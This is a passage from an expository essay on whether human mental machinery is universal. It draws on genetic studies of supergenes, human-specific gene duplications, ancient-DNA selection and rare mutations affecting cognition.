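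The other candidate, 8p23.1, is the largest known human inversion. It is more than four million letters long, nearly as long as the ruff's, but recombination has apparently reached its middle through pairs of swaps, which avoid the damage a single swap does. Only nine single-letter differences track its orientation closely in Europeans, and none changes a protein. Studies have linked the inversion with neuroticism and risky behaviour, but it does not keep two clearly different sets of genes apart. Campoy and colleagues also mention a much smaller inversion on chromosome 16, with reported links to intelligence, obesity and type 1 diabetes. All these links are statistical, and because the variants in a block are inherited together, it is hard to tell which is responsible.

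### Rarity as an advantage, and personality types

Lethal double copies are one way a minority form can persist. Another is frequency-dependent selection, in which a form does better the rarer it is, as rare proteins do against disease.

The same can happen with behaviour. In a standard model, animals meet in pairs over food that is worth V extra offspring. "Hawks" always fight, and the loser of a fight between two hawks suffers an injury that costs C offspring. "Doves" share with each other and retreat from hawks. A hawk does very well among doves but badly among other hawks. If C is greater than V, the two strategies do equally well when

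share of hawks = V / C

If food is worth 2 points and an injury subtracts 10, the population is stable when a fifth of the animals are hawks. It is also stable when every animal behaves as a hawk a fifth of the time, so a stable mixture of behaviours doesn't prove that there are different kinds of animal.

Some biologists have applied this reasoning to human personality. Tooby and Cosmides report W. D. Hamilton's suggestion that social life offers many different niches, and so may preserve genetic variety in psychological traits. They accept that it could preserve variety in single genes, and in genes that turn a shared mechanism up or down. For personality types to be morphs, however, a whole set of traits would have to vary together and make sense as a strategy, which heritability alone would not show. Finding that large, strong people were aggressive and small, weak people were restrained,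 for example, would be evidence in favour.

Even a pattern like that could come from a single shared mechanism. Suppose everyone has a mechanism that gauges their own strength and makes them more aggressive the stronger they are. Because strength is partly genetic, aggression will then be heritable too, even though nobody has a gene specifically for aggression.

By these standards H2 does not define a personality type. It is associated with differences in mood and education, but also in blood cells, lung function, bone density and hair loss, and together these do not form a recognisable strategy.

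### The dispute over human nature

The philosopher David Buller, in *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique*, denies that recombination guarantees a universal human nature. He argues that if it did, no sexually reproducing species could have genetic morphs, but many do. Males of the marine crustacean *Paracerceis sculpta*, for example, come in three sizes. Large males guard harems inside sponges, small ones sneak past them, and medium ones get in by imitating females. The three types reproduce equally successfully, and the differences between them are genetic.

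Tooby and Cosmides allow for genetic switches, so the crustacean would refute them only if each size of male needed its own large set of genes. The ruff is therefore a better counterexample to their view. The crustacean does count against the stronger view that recombination rules out every genetic morph.

Buller argues more convincingly that a difference in design does not require hundreds of differing genes, since the gene SRY produces one by itself. Following the biologist David Sloan Wilson, he thinks single genes could cause many other differences between people's adaptations. Tooby and Cosmides expect such single-gene switches to be rare, but admit that they cannot rule them out. Recombination therefore makes it likely that people have the same genes for complex machinery, but only evidence about people can show whether a switch gives some of them a different design.

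Buller adds that differences of degree can grow into differences of kind. The two sexes probably began with ordinary variation in the size of reproductive cells. Selection favoured large cells, which stored more food, and small ones, which moved faster, over those in between. For human minds to split in this way, people with intermediate traits would have to leave fewer descendants than people at either extreme.

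He also rejects the comparison with *Gray's Anatomy*. Even if everyone has a brain with two hemispheres, the finer mechanisms inside it may differ. Two eyes and two hands are much older than our species, so they are weak evidence about machinery that evolved recently. Both points are fair, and they make the case for uniform mental machinery depend more on the argument from recombination. Buller himself thinks the main human mental adaptation is the brain's plasticity, its capacity to build specialised circuits in response to experience. But if that capacity is a complex adaptation, the argument from recombination applies to it too.

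The philosopher David Hull, whom Buller cites, argued against a different claim, that the traits universal in a species at one time reveal its nature in any interesting sense. A species is a lineage that keeps changing, so a trait that everyone has today may be rare or gone later. Premise 1 is compatible with Hull's argument because it concerns only what nearly everyone has now.

Edouard Machery defends a modest idea of human nature, defining it as the traits that people tend to have because of how their species evolved. No such trait is required for being human, so the definition allows for exceptions and later changes. Walking on two legs counts as part of human nature, but the belief that water is wet does not, because people learn it, even though everyone holds it. Buller would object that the definition leaves out adaptations found only in a minority, which he wants to include.

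Hull and Machery agree that no fixed set of traits defines the human species, but disagree about whether what remains should be called "human nature". Their disagreement doesn't affect the argument about scientists, but Buller's dispute with Tooby and Cosmides does, and it is about facts that family and genome studies can check.

### What a scientist morph would look like

Suppose a switch or a supergene gave some people scientific machinery that others lack. If one copy were enough, as it is for satellites, a carrier with one copy and a partner with none would pass the machinery to about half their children, and the rest would lack it altogether. Apart from new mutations, every carrier would have a carrier parent. If two copies were necessary, the machinery would usually appear in children whose parents both lacked it, and each full sibling of such a child would have a 1 in 4 chance of having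 it too. In either case, identical twins would both have the machinery or both lack it, though one of them might never study science.

Looking only at careers would blur these patterns, because children often follow their parents into a career for other reasons. Testing people on whatever the machinery does would be more informative. If having the machinery made a large difference, scores would form two clusters, and siblings would often fall into different ones.

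If a genetic switch gave scientists a different kind of mind, genome data would show unrelated scientists sharing a version of some stretch of DNA that other people lacked. That stretch might be a single gene, or it might be a supergene, a long block of DNA that differs in many places from the ordinary version and very rarely recombines with it.

An effect that large is not hard to find. Geneticists located the ruff's supergene with a sample of 41 unrelated birds. The 2017 study *GWAS meta-analysis reveals novel loci and genetic correlates for general cognitive function* scanned the genomes of 35,298 people and found two new single-letter variants associated with performance on mental tests. If 1 per cent of those people had carried a switch that raised their scores by two standard deviations, it would have explained about 4 per cent of the variance in scores. A scan of that size would easily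 have detected it, provided the study's DNA markers tracked the switch.

A sample of 35,298 people would almost certainly have missed a morph found in only one person in a million. Researchers would do better to compare the genomes of outstanding scientists with those of other people. If most of the scientists carried the same rare block, a few dozen of them would be enough to reveal it.

A morph that depended on an environmental cue would not show up in such a comparison. The evidence for it would be an early experience that led some children to develop machinery that others never did, even though all of them were born with the genes for it.

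## Evidence that all human populations share the same machinery

A human population could have evolved its own mental machinery only by living apart for a long time, so the populations to check first are the ones that separated earliest. If they have a capacity that everyone else has, the ancestors they share with everyone else probably had it before the separation.

### Language and the oldest split

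Geneticists broadly agree that the earliest division among living people separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from the ancestors of everyone else. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, use this division to date the capacity for language. If that capacity had evolved later, some people today should have no language or communicate in a fundamentally different way. But every population has full language, and the world's 7,000 or so languages have much in common in their sounds, grammar and meanings. The capacity should therefore be at least as old as the division.

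The division is hard to date. Mutations accumulate at a fairly steady rate, so researchers can use the differences between two copies of a stretch of DNA to estimate how long ago the copies had a common ancestor. Two human copies differ at about one letter in 1,000. If each copy gains one mutation per two billion letters per year, they have been diverging for about a million years. But much of that divergence happened before the ancestral population divided. Researchers have to model how much, and their estimates vary.

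Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 studies published between 2007 and 2023, noted the lower and upper date from each, and took the medians:

| Kind of DNA | Studies | Median lower and upper dates (years ago) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 9 | 108,000–162,000 | 135,000 |
| Y chromosome, from the father | 3 | 120,000–156,000 | 138,000 |
| Mitochondrial DNA, from the mother | 3 | 90,000–130,000 | 110,000 |

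They settle on 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. That margin looks too narrow, because the individual studies' dates range from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago, and newer evidence points to a much earlier separation. Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, sequenced 28 southern Africans who lived between about 10,200 and 150 years ago. All those who lived more than 1,400 years ago had a genetic make-up outside the range found in people alive today. *Ancient southern Africans took genetic evolution in a new direction*, in Science News, reports that this population evolved largely independently from around 300,000 years ago until the last few millennia.

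By the same reasoning, language would be at least 300,000 years old. In *On the antiquity of language*, Dediu and Levinson (2013) had already argued that recognisably modern language is even older, predating the common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals, about half a million years ago.

One objection to the inference is that language might have evolved on one side after the division and reached the other later through interbreeding, since the two sides did not stay completely apart. The date would then be wrong, but everyone would still end up with the same machinery, which is what premise 1 needs.

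Interbreeding also can't explain much here. Jakobsson and colleagues found gene flow out of southern Africa more than 8,000 years ago, but no sign of gene flow into it until about 1,400 years ago, or roughly 48 generations. If the newcomers then supplied a quarter of the local ancestry, one of their alleles would need an advantage of about 12 per cent to go from a frequency of 25 per cent to 99 per cent in that time. That is a very large advantage, and many genes would need it at once to spread a complex capacity. Also, people at Blombos Cave in South Africa were engraving regular patterns on ochre about 77,000 years ago, which many archaeologists take as a sign of symbolic thought.

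Genes for language could have spread from southern Africa instead, but only if they did so early enough to reach the people who settled the other continents. *What is human language, when did it evolve* raises a similar difficulty for the theory that a genetic change produced language 40,000 years ago. People had already spread from Africa to other parts of the world by around 70,000 years ago, so it is hard to see how the change could have reached them all.

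The other objection is that the capacity evolved separately in each population, through convergent evolution. Simple traits do sometimes evolve more than once. For example, different mutations let adults in Europe and East Africa digest milk. But a complex capacity that depends on dozens of interacting genes would be unlikely to evolve with the same design twice. If the designs differed, children from one population should have trouble learning the other's languages.

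### Children raised in another culture

Families in Europe and North America have adopted well over 100,000 Korean children since the 1950s. Those who arrive as babies grow up speaking Swedish, French or English as their first language and learn algebra from the same textbooks as their classmates. In the other direction, a raiding party in 1704 captured seven-year-old Eunice Williams, the daughter of an English minister in Massachusetts. She grew up among the Mohawk near Montreal, forgot her English, married there and never moved back.

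If each population had machinery fitted to its own way of life, children adopted into another population would lack something their new surroundings required. A child who succeeds there must have the necessary mechanisms. One such child proves little about the rest of its birth population, but thousands of ordinary adoptees are good evidence that nearly everyone in it has these mechanisms.

Adoption cases are much less informative about differences of degree. Adoptive parents are often richer than average, some children spend their first months in poor orphanages, and classmates may treat children differently because of their appearance. Any of these could cause adoptees to score higher or lower on a test than the children around them.

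Few adoptions cross the oldest division between human populations. The nearest equivalent is that whole communities of Khoisan descent now speak Afrikaans, which developed from Dutch, as their first language. Many of these people also have European or other African ancestors, so this is weaker evidence than an adoption would be, but it does not suggest any difference in the capacity for language.

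### Brown's human universals

Donald Brown's *Human Universals* (1991) describes traits that anthropologists have found in every society known to ethnographers. His list has several hundred entries, including gossip, jokes and marriage. Some are close to scientific reasoning, such as classification, conjecture, abstract thought and the logical notion of "not". If populations had different machinery for reasoning, it would be surprising to find all of these in societies with hardly any contact with one another.

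Brown's list of universals is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because a custom can be universal without any machinery specific to it. People everywhere cook, but that may be because cooking is a very good idea that they either kept from their ancestors or reinvented. Brown also mostly recorded what people visibly do and say, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

A more serious problem for the argument about scientists is that the list describes societies, not individuals. If only one person in fifty had the machinery for conjecture, every village of a few hundred people would still contain several such people, and anthropologists would hear their conjectures and add conjecture to the list. Brown's universals are therefore evidence against differences between populations, but they provide little evidence about whether a gifted minority within each population has something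 extra.

Some of the entries may also be wrong. Counting is on the list, but the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon apparently have no words for exact numbers. Number words could be an invention they never needed, so lacking them is not evidence that the Pirahã have different machinery.

### Genes that only humans have

Researchers can also check directly whether everyone has the genes that distinguish human brains from those of other apes. Several of these genes arose when a copying error duplicated a long stretch of DNA, leaving a spare copy of a gene that was free to change. According to Song, Greenberg and colleagues in *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*, NOTCH2NL and ARHGAP11B affect how the brain produces nerve cells, and SRGAP2C affects how the branches of those cells form and mature.

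Dennis, Harshman and colleagues, in *The evolution and population diversity of human-specific segmental duplications*, examined 33 families of genes that have extra copies only in humans. They looked for families that met three conditions:

- Everyone has extra copies.
- No common mutation cuts the protein short.
- At least one human tissue uses the gene.

Ten gene families passed, including those of SRGAP2C and ARHGAP11B. ARHGAP11B passed despite a common mutation that looked disabling, because the mutation lies in a stretch that cells cut out before they make the protein.

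None of the 2,367 people whose genomes Dennis and colleagues checked lacked the extra copies in these ten families. When a sample of n people contains no exceptions, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit for their share of the population, with 95 per cent confidence, at

3 / n

Here that is 3 / 2,367, or about 0.13 per cent. If a few people in every thousand lacked these copies, some of them would probably have appeared in the sample, but if only one in 10,000 did, the sample could have missed them.

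Dennis and colleagues chose the ten families partly because they were uniform, so these families can't show that human-specific genes are generally uniform. In fact, for 11 of the 23 duplicated regions they surveyed, at least one healthy person had no extra copies. Most people have extra copies of TCAF1 and TCAF2, two neighbouring genes involved in sensing cold, but 17 people in the sample had the same number as Neanderthals. The better evidence is that SRGAP2C and ARHGAP11B, which researchers had already linked to brain development, were in the uniform group.

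Better sequencing has revealed more genes of this kind. Older methods read DNA in short pieces, which makes it hard to tell which of several nearly identical copies a piece came from. Using a complete human genome as a guide, *Human-specific gene expansions contribute to brain evolution* identified 362 gene copies that are present in every modern genome tested and active in the brain.

NOTCH2NL, which has three working versions in humans, varies more. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) examined 69 sets of chromosomes, just over half of them from people of African origin. All 69 had NOTCH2NLA, but four lacked NOTCH2NLC and 23 lacked NOTCH2NLB. If a third of sets lack NOTCH2NLB, about one person in nine has no copy of it.

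In the 23 sets without NOTCH2NLB, the sequence of NOTCH2NLA appears to have overwritten it, so these people have extra copies of one version in place of the other. The two proteins differ by only a few of their building blocks, so any effect on the brain is probably a matter of degree rather than a gap in the machinery.

The most awkward case is TBC1D3, a gene family that may have helped to enlarge the frontal cortex. *Independent expansion, selection, and hypervariability of the TBC1D3 gene family in humans* reports that sets of chromosomes can differ by as many as 20 copies. It is strange that these differences matter so little if the family is important. *NPEPPS segmental duplication drives position effect expression of TBC1D3* offers an explanation. It reports that a single copy accounts for 45 to 96 per cent of the family's activity, so most of the others may do very little.

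Jeong, Dishuck and colleagues (2025) surveyed 85 people in *Structural polymorphism and diversity of human segmental duplications* and found that the gene families with the most variable copy numbers included genes for digesting starch, fighting infection and sustaining pregnancy. The least variable family, HYDIN, has a human-specific copy that is active in nerve cells. This pattern roughly fits the disease theory of genetic variation, although some uniform families have no particular connection to the brain.

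Jeong and colleagues also compared populations in a larger sample of 2,196 people. Average copy number differed between African and non-African people in 263 of the 1,171 variable families they tested, and was usually higher in Africans. But the averages differed by more than 15 per cent in only 22 families.

### Variation within and between populations

Genes outside these duplicated regions also vary mostly among people of the same population. Tooby and Cosmides cite estimates that 85 per cent of human genetic variation is within local populations, 8 per cent is between tribes or nations of the same "race", and 7 per cent is between "races".

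Such figures come from comparing the variation within populations to the variation in all of them combined. For a gene with two alleles, a standard measure of variation is p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of one allele. If that allele has a frequency of 40 per cent in one population and 60 per cent in another of the same size, the variation within each is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In the two combined, the frequency is 50 per cent and the variation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So 96 per cent of the variation (0.24 / 0.25) is within the populations and 4 per cent is between them.

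The statistician A. W. F. Edwards pointed out in 2003 that populations can be told apart genetically despite such figures, because small differences at many genes add up. In the example, someone who sees one copy of the gene can guess which population it came from and be right 60 per cent of the time. With one copy of each of 100 such genes, the guess is right about 98 per cent of the time. The 85 per cent is also an average, so it doesn't rule out a large difference in a particular gene.

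Fixed differences, where everyone in one population has one allele and everyone in another has a different one, are more relevant. If only one population had a complex mental mechanism, there should be many fixed differences, because recombination would break the mechanism up unless nearly everyone in that population had the genes for it. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found only a handful between human populations, hardly more than chance would produce. This is the best genetic evidence that no population has complex machinery of its own. It does not exclude a single-gene switch, which would need only one fixed difference.

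### Selection in the last ten thousand years

Human populations kept evolving after they separated. Akbari and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 people alive today. For each variant, they first predicted its frequency from how the people were related, then tested whether knowing when each person lived improved the prediction. They treated a steady trend that ancestry could not explain as evidence of selection. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome, many of them connected with immunity. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, agrees with them that human evolution has accelerated.

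They also looked for selection on traits that many genes influence, using polygenic scores. Geneticists first estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a trait in living people, and then add up the effects of the variants a person carries:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Here x is the number of copies of a variant the person has (0, 1 or 2) and β is the estimated effect of each copy. Over ten thousand years, the average score rose by 0.74 standard deviations for performance on intelligence tests, 0.63 for years of schooling and 1.12 for household income. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago.

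Akbari and colleagues took several precautions against a false result. The trend for schooling also appeared when they used allele effects estimated in East Asians, whose population history could not have produced the same errors. It appeared more weakly with effects from studies that compare members of the same family. Selection therefore probably favoured many of these alleles.

The reason is much less clear. Hardly anyone went to school for most of this period, and many of the same alleles are associated with a lower risk of diabetes, so selection may have been acting on something else. The score for brain volume showed no trend. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection over 15,000 years on variants linked to dyslexia. In a sample of 3,244 ancient people, *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language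 abilities in present-day humans* found that a score for general cognition rose, while a score based on language-related variants in regions that changed quickly during human evolution stayed flat.

Even if selection did favour some mental ability, a higher average score would not mean that people had gained new machinery. Suppose 1,000 alleles affect a trait equally and independently, each with a frequency of 50 per cent. People then carry an average of 1,000 favourable copies out of a possible 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 22. To raise the average by 0.74 standard deviations, selection has to add only about 17 copies per person, which it can do by raising the frequency of each allele from 50 to 50.8 per cent. This adds no new genes, and if the spread stays the same, about 23 per cent of the earlier population scored above the later average.

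A new complex mechanism would require many interdependent alleles to spread to nearly everyone. Ancient DNA shows that selection was often too unsteady to do this. One allele that raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost zero to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to about 3 per cent. Akbari and colleagues note that if selection this widespread had continued in the same directions for tens of thousands of years, populations would now have many fixed differences between them.

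### Why polygenic scores cannot rank populations

Comparing average polygenic scores can't show which populations have more of some ability, partly because the variants in the scores are often only markers. Geneticists rarely know which piece of DNA causes an effect, so they use a nearby variant that tends to accompany it. Suppose a marker accompanies a useful allele 90 per cent of the time in Europeans, but recombination has left the two unrelated in another population. If the marker is common there, it will raise the average score without indicating that people have the useful allele. Studies of Europeans can also miss useful alleles that are common only in other populations.

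Ancestry can produce differences that look like selection. When Akbari and colleagues tested the score for height without correcting for ancestry, they found a trend over time so strong that chance would produce it less than once in 10¹⁵⁸ tries. The trend disappeared when they corrected for ancestry. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* likewise links height differences between northern and southern Europe to steppe ancestry rather than selection.

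The estimated effects also depend on the society in which researchers measured them. If teachers in one country gave more encouragement to tall pupils, alleles for height would be associated with more years of schooling there, and a population of tall herders on another continent would get a high schooling score without having any special aptitude for school. Parents' genes cause a similar problem because they affect the home in which a child grows up, so a score can include effects of upbringing that would be different or absent elsewhere.

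These problems also apply to comparisons between the past and the present. The scores from ancient genomes show which alleles became more common, but not how well a child born ten thousand years ago would have done in a modern school.

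## What a single mutation can remove and what it can add

Ancient DNA shows what selection can do with existing alleles over thousands of years. Premise 2 is that, in a single generation, a new mutation can disable complex machinery but cannot add to it. If a mutation could add to it, a great physicist might have a mental mechanism that neither parent had, even if everyone else had the same machinery.

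Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025), in *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, compared the DNA of parents and children in a family of 28 people. They estimate that each child has between 98 and 206 new mutations, meaning changes that neither parent has, and that about 75 of these swap one DNA letter for another. Between 75 and 81 per cent of new mutations come from the father, and older fathers pass on more. About 1.5 per cent of human DNA codes for protein, so a child has on average about one new single-letter change in that part.

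### Why breaking is easier than building

A cell reads a gene three letters at a time. Each group of three either specifies one building block of a protein or marks its end. A gene for a protein of 500 building blocks therefore has 1,500 letters, and because each letter can change into any of three others, there are 4,500 possible single-letter changes. In a typical gene they divide up roughly like this:

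- About 190 create an early stop, so the cell makes only part of the protein.
- About 3,200 replace one building block with another.
- About 1,100 make no difference to the protein.

A loss-of-function mutation stops a gene from doing its job. Most early stops do this, and so do some of the replacements. Deleting a single letter usually does too, because the cell then misreads every later group of three letters. A replacement can also improve a protein, but selection has had a very long time to spread improvements that need only one mutation, so there are probably few left.

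Porubsky and colleagues put the mutation rate at 1.17 single-letter changes per 100 million letters per generation. With about 130 million births a year, any particular change then arises in roughly one baby a year worldwide. About 190 babies a year have a new early stop in the example gene, because there are 190 ways to make one. An improvement that needs one particular change also turns up about once a year. If it needs k particular changes at the same time, the average wait is

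years = 1 / (130,000,000 × (7.8 × 10⁻⁹)ᵏ)

where 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ is the chance that a baby has one particular new change in either of its two copies of a gene. For two changes the wait is about 130 million years. For three it is more than a million times the age of the universe.

These figures assume that only one set of changes would work. If a million different pairs would work, one of them would appear about once a century. Nobody knows how many sets of changes would produce a new mental mechanism, so the arithmetic illustrates the difficulty but doesn't prove that such a mechanism can't arise this way. But each further change multiplies the wait by more than 100 million, and the number of workable sets would have to grow just as fast to keep the wait from getting longer.

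Complex machinery still evolves, because its parts can spread one after another. Premise 2 rules out only a whole mechanism appearing in one child.

### The KE family

The best-known mutation that damages a mental capacity occurs in a London family known as the KE family. About half the members of three generations have a severe speech disorder. They struggle with the rapid sequences of mouth movements that speech requires, and they have trouble with grammar, even in writing. In 2001 Cecilia Lai, Simon Fisher and colleagues traced the disorder to a single changed letter in the gene FOXP2. Every affected member has one changed copy of the gene and one normal copy.

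Mice and songbirds also have FOXP2, which newspapers called the language gene, and the human protein differs from the chimpanzee's in only two of its roughly 700 amino acids. The protein regulates many other genes while the brain develops. The case of the KE family shows that normal speech requires two working copies of FOXP2, but not that the gene supplies the capacity for speech. A mutation in a necessary gene can impair speech even if that gene could not produce speech on its own.

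The mutation has damaged the affected family members' machinery for language without removing it. They still talk, and some score in the normal range on non-verbal tests.

### Broken genes in the general population

Mutations in many other genes can cause this kind of harm. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) draws on a database of 2,020 genes that are confirmed or probable causes of developmental disorders, many of which involve intellectual disability. It also examines how broken genes affect adults, most of whom have no such diagnosis.

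The study used UK Biobank, a research project with health and genetic data on about 500,000 British volunteers. It searched the protein-coding DNA of 454,787 participants for very rare variants that cut a protein short. For each gene, it compared carriers of European ancestry with non-carriers of the same ancestry on years of schooling, reaction time and a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Eight genes passed a significance threshold adjusted for the thousands of genes tested on each measure.

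| Gene | Measure | Carriers | Average difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDM5B | Schooling | 204 | −0.31 |
| KDM5B | Reasoning | 79 | −0.55 |
| BCAS3 | Schooling | 86 | −0.42 |
| GIGYF1 | Schooling | 91 | −0.49 |
| ADGRB2 | Schooling | 71 | −0.66 |
| SLC8A1 | Schooling | 18 | −0.99 |
| ANKRD12 | Reasoning | 53 | −0.69 |
| CACNA1A | Reasoning | 29 | −0.82 |
| RC3H2 | Reasoning | 16 | −1.13 |

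The largest differences come from the fewest carriers and are probably overestimates, because in a very small group only an unusually large difference passes the threshold. The direction of the differences is more informative than their size. The tests could detect a benefit as readily as a harm, and Chen and colleagues tested more than 15,000 genes for links to schooling, but carriers did worse in all eight cases. This is good evidence that breaking a gene rarely helps much, but we can infer little from it about changes that alter a protein without breaking it.

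Carriers of a broken copy of KDM5B have on average 1.51 fewer years of schooling than non-carriers. By comparison, a typical common variant associated with schooling is linked to a difference of 1.4 weeks. About one in 1,900 UK Biobank participants is a carrier, yet most of them live ordinary lives. Three participants had a KDM5B variant that doctors classify as a cause of intellectual disability, but none of them had a diagnosis.

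This is probably because they still have one working copy. People with two broken copies have a developmental disorder with intellectual disability. Chen and colleagues found the same gradation in mice. Mice with one broken copy did worse than normal on tests of spatial memory and object recognition, and mice with two did worse still. So a mutation that disables a gene may only weaken the mechanism the gene helps build.

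Later studies have extended the list. van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias*, raised the sample to 438,285 by estimating reasoning scores for UK Biobank participants who had never taken the test, and linked rare variants in 26 genes to the scores. The estimates correlate at only 0.46 with real scores and probably pick up some influences other than reasoning, such as family income. Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, studied 76,783 people without schizophrenia and also found lower cognitive scores in those with damaging variants in genes that rarely tolerate them.

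Damaging variants seem to matter most in childhood. In *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026) followed 6,495 British children and found that those with more of these variants had lower IQ scores. The association weakened between the ages of 4 and 16, most clearly among low scorers. Some children may partly catch up, which would help explain why apparently healthy parents can carry variants linked to disability in their children.

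Such variants can have large effects on individuals, but they are too rare to explain much of the variation across the population. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare variants in protein-coding DNA account for 1 per cent of the variation in adult cognitive performance, so most people who fail physics do not fail because of such a variant.

### Severe and mild disability

If some people lack part of the usual machinery, many of them are probably among those with severe intellectual disability. One way to check is to test their siblings. If a disability comes from the same mixture of genes and family circumstances that makes other people differ in intelligence, siblings will share some of that mixture and score below average, but they should score normally if it comes from a new mutation or an accident at birth.

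Reichenberg, Cederlöf and colleagues applied this reasoning to more than a million sibling pairs in *Discontinuity in the genetic and environmental causes of the intellectual disability spectrum* (2015), using Swedish and Israeli tests of military conscripts. They counted anyone who scored in the lowest 3 per cent as having mild disability, and identified people with severe disability from medical records. The table gives brothers' average scores on a nine-point scale.

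| | All brothers | Brothers of people with mild disability | Brothers or sisters of people with severe disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5.10 | 3.31 | 5.17 |
| Israel | 5.49 | 3.36 | 4.90 |

In Sweden, brothers of people with mild disability scored the equivalent of about 14 IQ points below average, while siblings of people with severe disability scored normally. Reichenberg and colleagues also describe the Israeli siblings of people with severe disability as normal, which is slightly generous. These siblings scored between 4 and 5 IQ points below average, a gap that chance would not easily produce with 297 pairs. The gap is still far smaller than for mild disability, although the disability itself is much worse.

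Twin data suggest that the family resemblance in mild disability is largely genetic. Identical twins of people in the lowest group averaged 1.96 on the nine-point scale, while fraternal twins averaged 2.78.

Normal scores among siblings show only that they do not share the cause, which could be a new mutation, a lack of oxygen at birth or an infection during pregnancy. New mutations are a common cause. Wright (2013) reported on two sequencing studies that found them in about half of people with severe disability who had no larger disruption of their DNA. A much bigger Swedish study has since identified 37,787 people with intellectual disability. In *The origins of intellectual disability*, Plomin (2022) takes it to confirm that severe and profound disability have separate causes from the 90 per cent of cases that are mild or moderate, which belong to the low end of the normal range.

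This fits the argument about scientists well. A single mutation can do enough damage to put a person outside the normal range, while most people with mild intellectual disability seem to differ from others for the same reasons that other people differ from one another. But the two groups have no clear border, because a person with one broken copy of KDM5B may still score within the normal range.

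### Looking for the reverse among the most able

If single mutations could add mental machinery, some exceptionally able people should have siblings who are no better than average, just as some severely disabled people have siblings of normal ability. *Thinking positively* looked for this pattern in Swedish conscripts and their siblings and twins, and concluded that high intelligence has the same causes as intelligence in the normal range. It also warns that too small a sample makes this conclusion more likely, because the conclusion rests on finding no difference. A mutation that produced one genius in a million would be very hard to detect in such data.

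Geneticists have therefore also looked at the DNA of very able people. *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* (Spain, Pedroso and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,409 Americans who had done extraordinarily well on university entrance tests at the age of 12 with 3,253 people from the general population. It describes the high-scoring group both as having IQs above 170 and as the top 0.03 per cent. On the usual scale, the top 0.03 per cent starts at about 151, so these can't both be right. *Fine mapping genetic associations between the HLA region and extremely high intelligence*, which used almost the same people, gives a threshold of 147.

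None of the protein-altering variants that Spain and colleagues examined was reliably more common in the able group. The strongest candidate, in a gene called PLXNB2, showed no significant effect in two further samples of British children. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting any variant that explained more than 0.15 per cent of the variation in intelligence. An allele on 1 per cent of chromosomes would explain about that much if each copy raised IQ by about 4 points, so there are probably no common or fairly uncommon alleles with large benefits.

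The results for rare alleles were in the direction premise 2 would predict. Because the two groups differed in size, chance alone would have linked about 6.4 rare alleles to high intelligence for every one linked to ordinary intelligence, but the actual ratio was 3.4 to 1. Rare alleles therefore seem to lower intelligence more often than they raise it, though Spain and colleagues could not rule out that a difference in ancestry between the groups explains the result.

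A second search, *A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence* (2018), compared 1,238 people of similarly high ability with 8,172 others. Three variants in the gene ADAM12 passed the threshold, but studies of intelligence or schooling in the normal range found no such association. Otherwise, the genetic influences on extreme intelligence overlapped heavily with those on intelligence in the rest of the population (a correlation of 0.86), which are mostly common variants of small effect.

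Neither search tests premise 2 directly. Spain and colleagues used a chip that detects only catalogued variants, so it would have missed a mutation that first appeared in one of the 1,409 children. A better test would be to sequence very able people and their parents, and check whether new mutations fall in the same few genes more often than expected by chance. This method has identified many of the genes behind severe disability.

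### One gene and a new colour

Colour vision provides the clearest evidence against premise 2 as it stands. People usually have three kinds of cone, the cells in the eye that detect colour, each with a different light-sensitive protein called an opsin. According to *Cone Opsins and Inherited Retinal Disease*, ordinary mice have only two cone opsins and can't tell red from green.

Researchers bred mice in which a human opsin gene replaces one of the mouse's own. As *Colour and melanopsin mediated responses in the murine retina* explains, this shifts the cones' peak sensitivity to 556 nanometres, a yellowish green. The gene is on the X chromosome. Females have two X chromosomes, but each cell uses only one, so a female with one mouse version and one human version of the gene has some cones of each sort, as well as the short-wavelength cones that all mice have. These females learned to distinguish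 some colours that ordinary mice cannot.

One genetic change gave these animals an ability that their parents' strain lacked, though nobody altered the rest of their eyes or brains. *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* mentions a similar result in adult monkeys, which could tell more colours apart after gene therapy gave them a third opsin.

Almost everything the new ability requires was already there, including the retina, the nerve cells that compare signals from different cones, and a brain that can learn. Cones of the same kind respond similarly to natural scenes, and the modelling in *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* shows that the correlations among cone responses contain enough information to work out how many kinds of cone there are and which kind each cone is. A brain that could learn these correlations would need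 no extra genes to use a new opsin.

The paper also cautions that better discrimination does not prove that an animal sees a new dimension of colour. The animal might notice that two patches differ without seeing them as different hues.

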